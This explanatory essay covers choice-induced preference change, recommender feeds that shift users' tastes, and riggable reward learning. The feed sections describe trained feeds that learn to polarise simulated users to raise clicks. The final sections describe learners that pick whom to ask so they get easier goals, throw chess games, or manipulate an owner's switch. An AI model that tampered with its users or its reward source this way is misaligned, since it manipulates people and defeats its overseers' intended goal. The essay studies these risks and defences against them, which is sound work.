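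Twenty-seven students chose between two products they had rated almost equally, and learned nothing new about either. After Brehm corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle, their average rating of the chosen product had risen by 0.26 and that of the rejected one had fallen by 0.66, widening the gap by 0.92. The gap widened by 0.62 for students whose initial ratings of the two products had been further apart, although the difference between these groups could have been chance. Another 30 students received a product as a gift, and their average corrected rating of it did not change, so owning something did not seem to be enough to make people like it more.

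Brehm explained the result with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. A student who picks the radio over the toaster gives up the toaster's good points and accepts the radio's bad ones. She can ease the discomfort this causes by thinking better of the radio and worse of the toaster. According to self-perception theory, a rival account, people work out what they like partly by noticing what they choose.

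Psychologists call this set-up the "free-choice paradigm" and the widening of the gap the "spread". For about fifty years, they took a positive spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences.

### How ratings spread when nobody changes

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the ratings can spread apart even if preferences stay fixed. Suppose 100 people each rate a blue mug and a red mug 6 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, so these people may not like the mugs equally. Say half of them really value the blue mug at 7 and the red one at 5, the other half have the opposite tastes, and everyone picks the mug they prefer 80% of the time.

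Now they rate the mugs again, and this time their ratings are right on average. The chosen mug averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 and the rejected one averages 5.4. The spread is 1.2, although nobody's tastes have changed. People tended to choose the mug they had underrated, so its rating was likely to rise anyway.

Another problem with Brehm's comparison with the gift group was that he left out the 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, while the gift group still included students who would have done the same. Brehm checked these 48 and concluded that leaving them out could not explain the main results. But when Chen and Risen made the same kind of comparison in their own experiment, they found a significant difference between two groups that did not differ once they took everyone's choices into account.

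The mistake is easier to see in an experiment by other researchers on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child who liked stickers A, B and C equally chose between A and B, and then between the rejected sticker, say B, and C. The researchers expected children to take B half the time if the first choice had changed nothing. But a child who picks A over B probably has one of three orders of preference, ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C in only one of them. So we should expect children to take B about a third of the time, and they took it 37% of the time.

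Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that it is incorrect as stated. Selinger and Tapp (2018) show in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* that the direction of the error depends on how far apart the options are. They simulated people with fixed preferences who ranked 12 objects. When these people chose between the objects they had ranked 7th and 9th, the gap widened by 0.38 places on average. When they chose between the top and bottom objects, it shrank by 1.03, because the top object can only fall and the bottom one can only rise. The average change over all possible pairs is exactly zero. The objection therefore holds for close pairs, which psychologists usually offer.

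### Separating the two explanations

Chen and Risen solved this with a control group that chose last. They had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the two they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking and half after it. In the group that chose last, the choice could not have caused any spread, because both rankings were already done.

The table shows this design applied to the mugs, along with a second design in which people choose without knowing which mug is which. In the last column, choosing a mug makes people like it 0.2 more and the other mug 0.2 less.

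| Order of events | Spread if tastes stay fixed | Spread if choosing changes tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, choose, rate | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Rate, rate, choose | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rate, choose blindly, rate | 0 | 0.4 |

An experimenter who used only the first design would see a spread in both cases and could not tell how much of it the choice caused. Subtracting the second row from the first gives that amount, and so does the blind choice.

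In Chen and Risen's experiment, the spread was 2.20 places for people who chose after the first ranking but before the second, and 1.75 for those who chose after both rankings, a difference that could easily have been chance. In their second study, 100 people knew they would definitely receive the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference that was close to significant (p = .06). So about 80% of the apparent effect in the first study, and about half in the second, appeared in people who had not yet chosen.

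Selinger and Tapp found that a control group isn't strictly necessary. An experimenter can offer everyone the same two objects, such as a toaster and a hairdryer, regardless of how each person ranked them. If preferences are fixed, swapping each person's first and second rankings doesn't change the average spread. But the swap also turns every widening of the gap between the two objects into an equal narrowing, so the average must equal its own negative, which means it is zero. Any reliable spread would therefore show that something had changed.

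Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, used blind choices. They asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations, then told them that pairs of destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see. People picked the left or right one. The screen actually showed only strings of symbols, and the computer told people afterwards which destination they had supposedly chosen. Their ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose, while those of the rejected ones did not change.

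In two further groups, a computer openly made the choice instead, and neither rating changed. People may have to believe that a choice was their own before it affects them. This fits the finding in ENS's experiments that people favoured good news only after choosing freely. But the choices were hypothetical, and Izuma and Murayama (2013) note in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that the effect is significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction.

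Blind choices separate the two explanations because they reveal nothing about what people want. A learner that measured its own influence this way would therefore have to use some of its questions on choices that taught it nothing about people's values. If it instead used a group that chooses last, it could learn from every choice, but it could measure only the average change across many people, not whether a particular person had changed.

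### How large the effect is

Researchers compare these experiments using Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary). If two groups have bell-shaped results and d is 0.4, the average person in the higher group scores above about 66% of the lower group.

Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with Chen and Risen's objection and found an effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of 18 studies. The best current estimate is 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), from *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021). They combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants in total, whose designs all avoid the problem. They found no evidence that a failure to publish negative results had produced the effect. Chen and Risen were right that the old method was flawed,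 but choosing does seem to affect later ratings.

This doesn't prove that dissonance is the cause. Selinger and Tapp point out that people may remember what they chose and give a second rating to match. A difficult choice may also make people think harder about the two options, so that their second ratings describe the same tastes more accurately. Either effect would produce a spread, even in a comparison with people who choose last. In Selinger and Tapp's simulations, more careful thinking had only a small effect on that comparison when the settings were realistic, but memory could matter more.

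*Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) cites a reanalysis of several studies, which found that people's later ratings were more informative about their choices than their earlier ratings were. If the spread between ratings of chosen and rejected options were only noise, the order of the ratings would make no difference. But thinking harder about the options would also make later ratings more informative, so the reanalysis doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed.

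It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Izuma and Murayama discuss a study that tested people again after three years. It didn't report a significant difference at that point between the earlier choices and choices made last. The choices made last also came three years after the others, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Experiments with a single choice also can't show what years of exposure to a recommender system would do.

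Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) found no effect of choosing on preferences in *Does choice change preferences?*, which used real money and no deception. Participants first chose between a target gamble and one that was obviously better or worse. For example, the target might offer a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50, and the alternative would replace the £4.70 with £4.50 or £4.90. The alternative was picked at random, so whether people took or rejected the target was random too. They then chose between the target and a new gamble that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

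Each person did this with eight targets. In the second round, people who had chosen the targets the first time chose them again an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and people who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. The main analysis included 586 people. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned the study to detect an effect of 0.2, half the size of Enisman and colleagues' estimate.

This is strong evidence that simply picking a gamble doesn't make it more attractive. But someone who turns down an obviously worse gamble has given up nothing, so dissonance theory wouldn't predict a change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that the effect of harder choices, where each option has its own advantages, is still an open question in economics. A gamble also has stated odds and payoffs, which may leave people less room to change their minds about it than about a holiday in Greece.

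Other evidence for dissonance has also been questioned. In an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, students told someone that a boring task had been interesting. Those paid $1 came to believe this more than those paid $20, presumably because $1 was too little to justify the lie. Later experiments had people write essays against their own views. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* repeated the essay experiment in several laboratories, and its results cast doubt on whether the method provides robust evidence for the theory.

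### Defending a choice one did not make

In choice-blindness experiments, someone looks at photographs of two faces and points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter uses a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

Some of these experiments also have people choose or rate the faces again later. People who missed the swap tend to view the face they originally rejected more favourably. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this. People's original choices suggest that they preferred the other face, so if their tastes had stayed fixed, their later answers should have favoured it.

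Izuma and Murayama count one such experiment among the well-designed studies that support a real effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic are more sceptical, because the experimenters deceive people, the choices have no consequences, and judgements of faces may be noisy and easy to sway. People who miss the swap may also have had only a weak preference.

The explanations suggest that asking people to confirm what a system has learned may be an unreliable check. If the system misreported someone's earlier choice, that person could sincerely defend the false version in detail, and their preference might shift in the process. If the misreport was deliberate, that would be manipulation.

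### Preferences that form when someone asks

The dispute so far has been about whether choosing reveals or changes a preference that people already have. The psychologist Paul Slovic, like Ghafouri and colleagues, argued that people often construct a preference when they need one. Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which many people would rather play a gamble with a good chance of a small prize than one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. A learner that only offered choices and a learner that only asked for prices could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same person.

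In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann mention. People turned the last two digits of their number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each of several products at that price. They then gave the most they would pay. People with higher numbers offered more, but nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number, which psychologists call an anchor, affected how much people would pay but not which wine they valued more.

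Alós-Ferrer and Granic point to later studies that question how far such findings extend. In one from 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that anchors had very weak effects on the prices people gave for everyday goods, and none for gambles. People may have a better idea of what a familiar product is worth to them.

Preferences may also keep shifting during a series of questions. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said what they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The researchers could predict choices better by assuming that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered the value of the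 rejected one, by an average of 18 cents.

This improvement alone doesn't show that values changed, because every choice also helps correct an inaccurate first price. Better evidence is that people who saw the same pair twice were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. This would not happen if values were fixed and each choice had its own random error. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people work out a snack's value while deciding, and that what they have in mind carries over to later choices. Someone who notices the fries on offer may realise they want something salty and then keep choosing salty snacks.

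Lee and Pezzulo describe a similar process with a chocolate bar and an orange. Someone might at first rate both highly for taste. Taste doesn't help them choose between the two, so they consider health and pick the orange. When they rate the two again, they give health more weight. It's hard to say whether this person changed their preference or discovered it, because they already knew that oranges were healthier and choosing only made that fact matter more.

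If people work out values in this way, a learner's questions could partly determine the answers it gets. In the café, the learner assumed that the gap between tea and coffee was between 0 and 8, so its first surcharge was 4. A learner that assumed a range from 0 to 16 would start at 8. If the drinker has no settled idea of what tea is worth, the higher first surcharge might make later ones seem reasonable, and the second learner would find a larger gap. Each learner would get consistent answers and could narrow its estimate to any precision.

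A learner could check for this by starting each person at a randomly chosen surcharge. If the average estimates were similar across starting points, the starting point would not matter much, though the questions could still be affecting everyone in the same way. If the averages differed, the learner might still be right that people prefer tea, but it would have no reason to treat any of its estimates as the gap that existed before it asked.

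## Recommendation feeds that change the tastes they predict

A recommendation feed learns what people like by showing them posts and recording which ones they click, watch or share. Software uses those records to predict which posts each person will engage with next, and fills the feed with them. If the posts also change what people like, later clicks partly reflect tastes that the earlier predictions created. The café owner's surcharges raised the same problem on a small scale, but they lasted only three mornings, while a feed keeps going for years.

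### Why a feed can gain by changing its users

Feeds have traditionally been myopic, meaning they pick whatever seems most likely to get a response now. A myopic feed may change people's tastes, but only by accident. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train feeds for engagement over a longer period. Such a feed can increase engagement by showing people things they dislike now if that makes them click more later.

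Suppose someone clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and a feed will show them 30 articles. Showing only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. But suppose right-wing articles annoy this person into becoming more partisan, so that after ten of them they click on 75% of left-wing articles. Showing ten right-wing articles and then twenty left-wing ones would get an average of 1 + 15 = 16 clicks. A myopic feed would not show the right-wing articles first, because each one gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing article would.

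Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a feed exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

They trained a feed with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on five simulated users: two left-wing, two right-wing and one centrist. As in the example, articles from the opposing side made partisan users click more on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The feed had no direct information about anyone's politics, only a count of the articles it had shown from each source and the clicks they got. It showed left-wing users mainly centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of its 30 recommendations,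 which revealed what kind of users they were. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles until about halfway, and mostly left-wing ones after that. Right-wing users got the reverse. The feed could not polarise the centrist, and showed them what they already liked.

The first recommendations work like the self-driving car's nudges, because the feed can't push someone towards an extreme until it has identified which extreme is closer.

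The researchers built in the assumption that opposing views polarise people, citing studies of social media users. The simulation therefore shows that an algorithm can find and use such a weakness, but it doesn't measure how common the weakness is. The gain from tampering was also small. A simple alternative that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy when a less harmful one would have done about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that, at least in this simulation, a platform could give up tampering without losing much reward.

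An obvious remedy is to reward the feed for the engagement predicted by a model of the person's original tastes, instead of for their actual clicks. But people's tastes also change on their own, so a better remedy would have to separate the changes the feed causes from those that would have happened anyway.

### Predicting and penalising a change in tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed the first full method for doing this before anyone deploys a new feed. It starts from logs of what earlier feeds offered and what people chose, and it assumes a preference model:

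chance of choosing an item ∝ the item's share of the feed × e^(β × the item's value to the person)

As before, β measures how consistently people choose. The item's share of the feed matters because people can only click on what they see. If a feed contains three times as many cooking videos as travel videos, someone who likes both equally will choose cooking three times as often.

A neural network then estimates each person's current tastes from their history. The logs don't record tastes, but the preference model turns each estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until those predictions fit the choices people made. To find out what a new feed would do, the researchers simulate it. The network estimates someone's tastes, the new feed offers a selection, the simulated person chooses, and the choice is added to their history for the next round. Averaging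 many runs shows how the new feed would change people's tastes.

The researchers don't try to define which changes are good. Instead, they name two courses that they consider fairly safe. Either tastes stay as they were at the start, or they develop as they would under a feed that picks items at random, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. The penalty for departing from these courses reduces to training the feed to maximise

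value by current tastes + value by initial tastes + value by random-feed tastes

where all three terms score the same items. Suppose a feed turns a fan of cooking videos into a fan of gambling videos. The gambling videos score well by the person's current tastes, but badly by the tastes they started with, and probably by those they would have developed under a random feed. The researchers gave the three terms equal weight, which leaves open the moral question of which of a person's changing preferences should count.

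The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true tastes. Tastes and items were directions on a circle. An item's value to a user was 1 if it matched the user's taste exactly, 0 if it was at a right angle to it and −1 if it was opposite. Users started near 130°, and their tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their tastes were near 80° and especially near 270°, so a feed could get more engagement by moving them to either direction. Tastes drifted mostly towards 80° under a random feed, but the feed trained for long-run engagement drove them to 270°.

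The table shows the average total value of the items that users chose in 1,000 simulated runs.

| Feed | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

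The first column shows engagement, which an ordinary feed tries to maximise, and the long-run feed without a penalty scores highest on it. But the items its users chose had almost no value by the tastes they started with, and negative value by the tastes they would have developed under a random feed. The myopic feed shifted tastes in the same direction, but less, so preventing a feed from planning ahead reduces the problem without removing it.

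The penalty reduced the long-run feed's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but a platform might disagree. The researchers trained the penalised feeds to maximise the sum in the last column, so the high scores there are evidence that the training worked, but not that people were better off.

The penalty also applies to good changes. A feed that got people interested in history would be penalized if a random feed would not have done the same. The researchers accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

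### What the logs leave out

Estimating what a feed did to someone's tastes requires knowing how those tastes would have developed without it. Suppose a group of people would choose cooking videos 30% of the time from a balanced selection in January. By June, after months of a feed that favours cooking, they would choose them 50% of the time. The feed may have caused the whole rise, or the group may have been taking up cooking anyway. If similar people with a different feed went from 30% to 45%, the cooking feed left the share only 5 points higher than the other feed would have. But a platform that gave everyone the same kind of feed would have no such comparison group in its logs.

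Having several feeds in the logs isn't enough either. If the platform gave the cooking feed to people it expected to grow fonder of cooking, those extra 5 points might reflect the platform's accurate predictions rather than the feed's influence. The comparison is most reliable when the platform assigns feeds at random.

Carroll and colleagues had unusually useful logs. Half of their 10,000 simulated histories came from a feed that picked a type of content at random each time. The other half came from a feed that showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time. The data were therefore close to those from a randomised experiment, and much of the data resembled what the random feed they used as a standard would produce. The logs of a platform that always showed people what they were most likely to click would contain far less variation in what each person was shown.

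Even with these logs, the estimates were least reliable about how people would otherwise have developed. The researchers used their learned model of users to train a long-run feed without a penalty, then scored the feed by random-feed tastes. The model's estimated score was 1.48 but the true score was −1.83, so the estimate made the feed look good for people by a standard it actually failed. The method still ranked the penalised feed above the unpenalised one, so it can be used to choose between those two, but not to certify that either is harmless.

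Logs may also begin only after a platform's earlier feeds have pushed people's tastes to an extreme. A forecast that starts from their present tastes will then miss that change. The researchers propose estimating people's original tastes from their later choices, then simulating a different feed from that starting point. In their tests, this method was generally less accurate than forecasting.

### Experiments on real feeds

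Several teams have now studied real feeds without a platform's cooperation. Their evidence is strongest for effects on what people see, weaker for effects on their attitudes and weakest for effects on their lasting tastes.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents.

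The researchers also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these. People rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. A system that infers people's preferences from time spent would therefore misjudge their preferences about political tweets.

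Asking people what they want has its own problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person wanted more like them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

To measure effects on attitudes, researchers have to change what people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts in 1,256 participants' X feeds for a week, after three days without changes. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Showing them fewer posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties raised this rating by 2.11 points, and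 showing them more lowered it by 2.48.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test, lasting six months, on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people. Five alternative rankings promoted material such as constructive posts, reliable news or content that both parties might value. Taken together, they reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so X's usual ranking evidently did not maximize the time they spent there.

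In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 active users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalties and feelings towards the two parties did not measurably change.

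Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, possibly because it had already changed whom they followed. Among people new to the algorithm, 11.7% ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't restore the feed someone would have had if they had never used it. This also affects Milli and colleagues' comparison, since Twitter's algorithm had probably influenced whom their participants followed.

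The people who switched the algorithm on already differed from those who switched it off, because each group had chosen or accepted its original feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but an unmeasured difference, such as a stronger desire for control, could still explain part of the asymmetry.

The timing of an experiment may also affect its result. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed month by month. The switch increased engagement in about a third of the months, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found that people engaged more with the algorithmic feed.

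None of these experiments measured lasting tastes directly. A follow lasts until someone cancels it, so people may keep getting an activist's posts out of inertia rather than because they have come to like them. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but the effect was no longer significant in the survey afterwards. The researchers measured warmth towards the other party only up to the day after the experiment. Stray and colleagues gave their last survey while the new rankings were still running, so they showed that an effect can last while the rankings are in place, but not that it would continue after they ended. To test this, researchers could give people different feeds for several months, then give them all the same selection and see whether their choices still differed weeks later.

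The experiments also can't show that any platform's algorithm has learned to tamper with its users. They show that feeds can change attitudes, but a feed could do that without being rewarded for it. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, proving tampering would require training the same algorithm on people its recommendations couldn't influence, which is possible only in a simulation.

### When random variation needs consent

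Some random variation in a feed measures people's tastes while hardly affecting them. For example, a platform can learn which of two similar recipes people prefer by randomly swapping their order. An experiment on how a feed changes tastes can't be as harmless, because it can detect a change only by causing one in some of its participants. That is a good reason to require their consent.

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. These participants had agreed to take part. People who don't notice a change can't object to it while it is happening, so researchers need their consent beforehand. Telling participants exactly what will change could affect their answers. A workable compromise is to describe the possible changes without saying which one each person will get.

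When a study can have lasting effects, researchers should do more than get consent at the start. Some people who switched on X's algorithm for Gauthier and colleagues' study probably still follow accounts they found because of it. Researchers could offer participants a list of the accounts they added during the study and a simple way to unfollow them.

Relying on volunteers also limits what a study can show. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for Stray and colleagues, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 62% of these were Democrats or leaned that way. People who would never install such an extension might react differently to the same posts. But a platform that ran no experiments on tastes would still influence them. It would still change its ranking from time to time, usually for everyone, and would lack the comparisons it needs to estimate the shifts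 a penalty is supposed to prevent.

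## A learner that picks whom to ask about its goal

A system that is still learning its goal can raise its score by making sure it learns an easy one, just as a feed can raise its score by making people easier to please. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traced this problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. A system may serve its current values best by influencing which values it acquires next.

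*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) states the problem mathematically. "Online" means that the learner pursues its goal while still finding out what the goal is, so the same actions affect both how well it does and what counts as doing well.

### One question, three kinds of learning

The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The child stands for the learner, an AI system, and the parent's answer becomes its goal. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the learner scores 10 if it gets the banker's goal and 1 if it gets the doctor's. Whether it can exploit this difference by choosing which parent to ask depends on what it expects each parent to say.

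| What the learner believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Does the choice of parent affect the goal? | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Never | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Only when they disagree, and not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
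| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Always | Riggable |

In the bottom row, the learner chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. A learning process is riggable if the learner can push its expected conclusion in some direction like this. To make "expected conclusion" precise, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions that the learner might end up with:

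e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R

Here h is everything the learner has done and observed by the end, and P(R | h) is the probability that its learning rule then assigns to the reward function R. The process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever the learner does next. In the top two rows, that expected value is half the banker's reward function plus half the doctor's, whichever parent the learner asks. In the bottom row, it is entirely the banker's or the doctor's, depending on which parent the learner asks.

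An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. There must be a rule that assigns a goal to each possible world μ, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The learner then uses its evidence only to find out which world it is in, and that world determines the goal. In the top row, both parents favour banking in one world and medicine in the other, so the learner can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

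The middle row fails this stricter condition because of the worlds in which the parents disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The learner becomes certain that its goal is banking if it asks the mother, and medicine if it asks the father. The same world would therefore have to imply both goals, but no rule can assign it both.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process is like a drug that has no effect on any patient. An unriggable one is like a drug that has no effect on average but may still help some patients and harm others.

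The learner follows the same rule in all three rows: it believes whichever parent it asks. Since only its beliefs differ between rows, an engineer can't tell whether a rule is riggable from the rule alone, and a learner that finds out more about its sources can start rigging a process it couldn't rig before.

### A goal that stays the same only on average

A learner can still manipulate an unriggable process in some ways. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether a learner plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its side to win. Before the flip, the learner can swap the goals, so that whichever side it plays, it scores when the other side wins. The probability that its goal will be for white to win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the learner swaps the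 goals and then plays to lose.

Such cases are also fragile, as Armstrong's *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) explains. Suppose the learner in the middle row finds the mother's diary before asking anyone, and the diary raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 90%. Asking her is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 on average, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process is no longer unriggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the diary would have changed the learner's expectations of both equally, and the learner would still have had no reason to prefer asking one over the other.

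By the paper's main theorem, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of possible worlds, that gives the same probabilities for what the learner will observe and the same average goal after each observation. The same behaviour is therefore best under both processes. Armstrong illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. The ghost possesses whichever parent the learner picks and answers for them. The learner still has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, as in the middle row, but the ghost's opinion alone now determines the goal.

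The theorem also works with the original parents, but only by assigning them strange goals. If both would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor's, so it penalizes success as a doctor, which neither parent proposed. If they disagree, the goal is half of each. A learner that hears "banker" from the mother can't tell which of these worlds it is in, and the average of the two goals is exactly the banker's reward function.

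The chess player also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, whose goal, set in advance, is for a particular colour to win. If this learner can choose which colour to play, playing the other colour and losing on purpose would be a sensible plan. So the theorem guarantees that an unriggable learner behaves as if it were discovering some fixed fact, but not that this is the fact people meant it to discover.

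### Giving up reward to get an easier goal

A riggable learner can make choices that are worse by every goal it might adopt. To illustrate this with the bottom row of the first table, we can add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies to both careers.

| Choice | Score by the banker's goal | Score by the doctor's goal | Goal the learner adopts | Score it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
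| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 for both a banker and a doctor. The learner still asks the mother, because it compares her 9 with his 1, even though those scores measure different things. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an unriggable learner which maximises its expected score never does it. A riggable learner doesn't always do it, but for every riggable process, one could make the learner do it by replacing the reward functions while keeping the structure of the learning the same.

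They then trained simulated learners in a small grid. The money and the stethoscope are each one square from the start, in opposite directions. The father is one square from the start and the mother is two. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move subtracts 0.1. A learner that has asked nobody gives the two goals equal weight. For comparison, they trained a second learner whose goal was whatever the mother would say if it asked her, whether or not it did. They treated her answer as correct.

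| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Score by its own count | Score by the mother's answer | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
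| Either, but both the same | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner can already predict that the mother will say "banker", but its rule counts only answers it has heard, so it makes a pointless trip of four extra moves.

In the second case, the same rule lets the learner avoid an answer that would lower its total. If it asked the father, it would have to fetch the stethoscope, for a total of 0.7. If it asks nobody, the banker's goal keeps half its weight, so taking the money counts for 5, or 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for the move. The true goal is medicine, so its actual total is −0.1.

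In the third case, the learner asks the father only because he is nearer. This does no harm when the parents agree, but when they disagree, the learner pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45.

These results illustrate the theory rather than test it, because the grid is small enough to work out the best behaviour by hand. The figure of 2.45 also depends on treating the mother's word as correct. With the father's word as the standard, the same behaviour would have scored 5.2. The grid shows what happens when designers have one source in mind but leave the learner free to consult another, not which parent the learner ought to believe.

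### Learning what someone would have said

The second learner uses what Armstrong and colleagues call a counterfactual method, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with a goal in an envelope. If the goal is what somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the learner can't affect it. If the goal is what the envelope will contain in an hour, the learner can write its own. The counterfactual method defines the goal as what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the learner on, so the learner can't change it. The learner could still put a note in the envelope, but the note wouldn't be evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

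To apply the method, designers choose a default policy π, a way of behaving that the learner need not actually follow. For each possible world, the learner works out what would happen under that policy and what its original rule would then conclude:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother. The answer she would give if the learner did so became a fact about the world, and the learner could use any evidence about it. When the learner could already predict her answer, it didn't need to ask.

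The drawback is that somebody has to choose the default beforehand and define "asking" and "parent" well enough for a machine to apply them in situations nobody foresaw. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". *Rigged reward learning* gives the example of a household robot with a switch that its owner can set to "tidy" or "cook". If cooking brings more reward, the robot gains by setting the switch to "cook" itself or by manipulating the owner into doing so.

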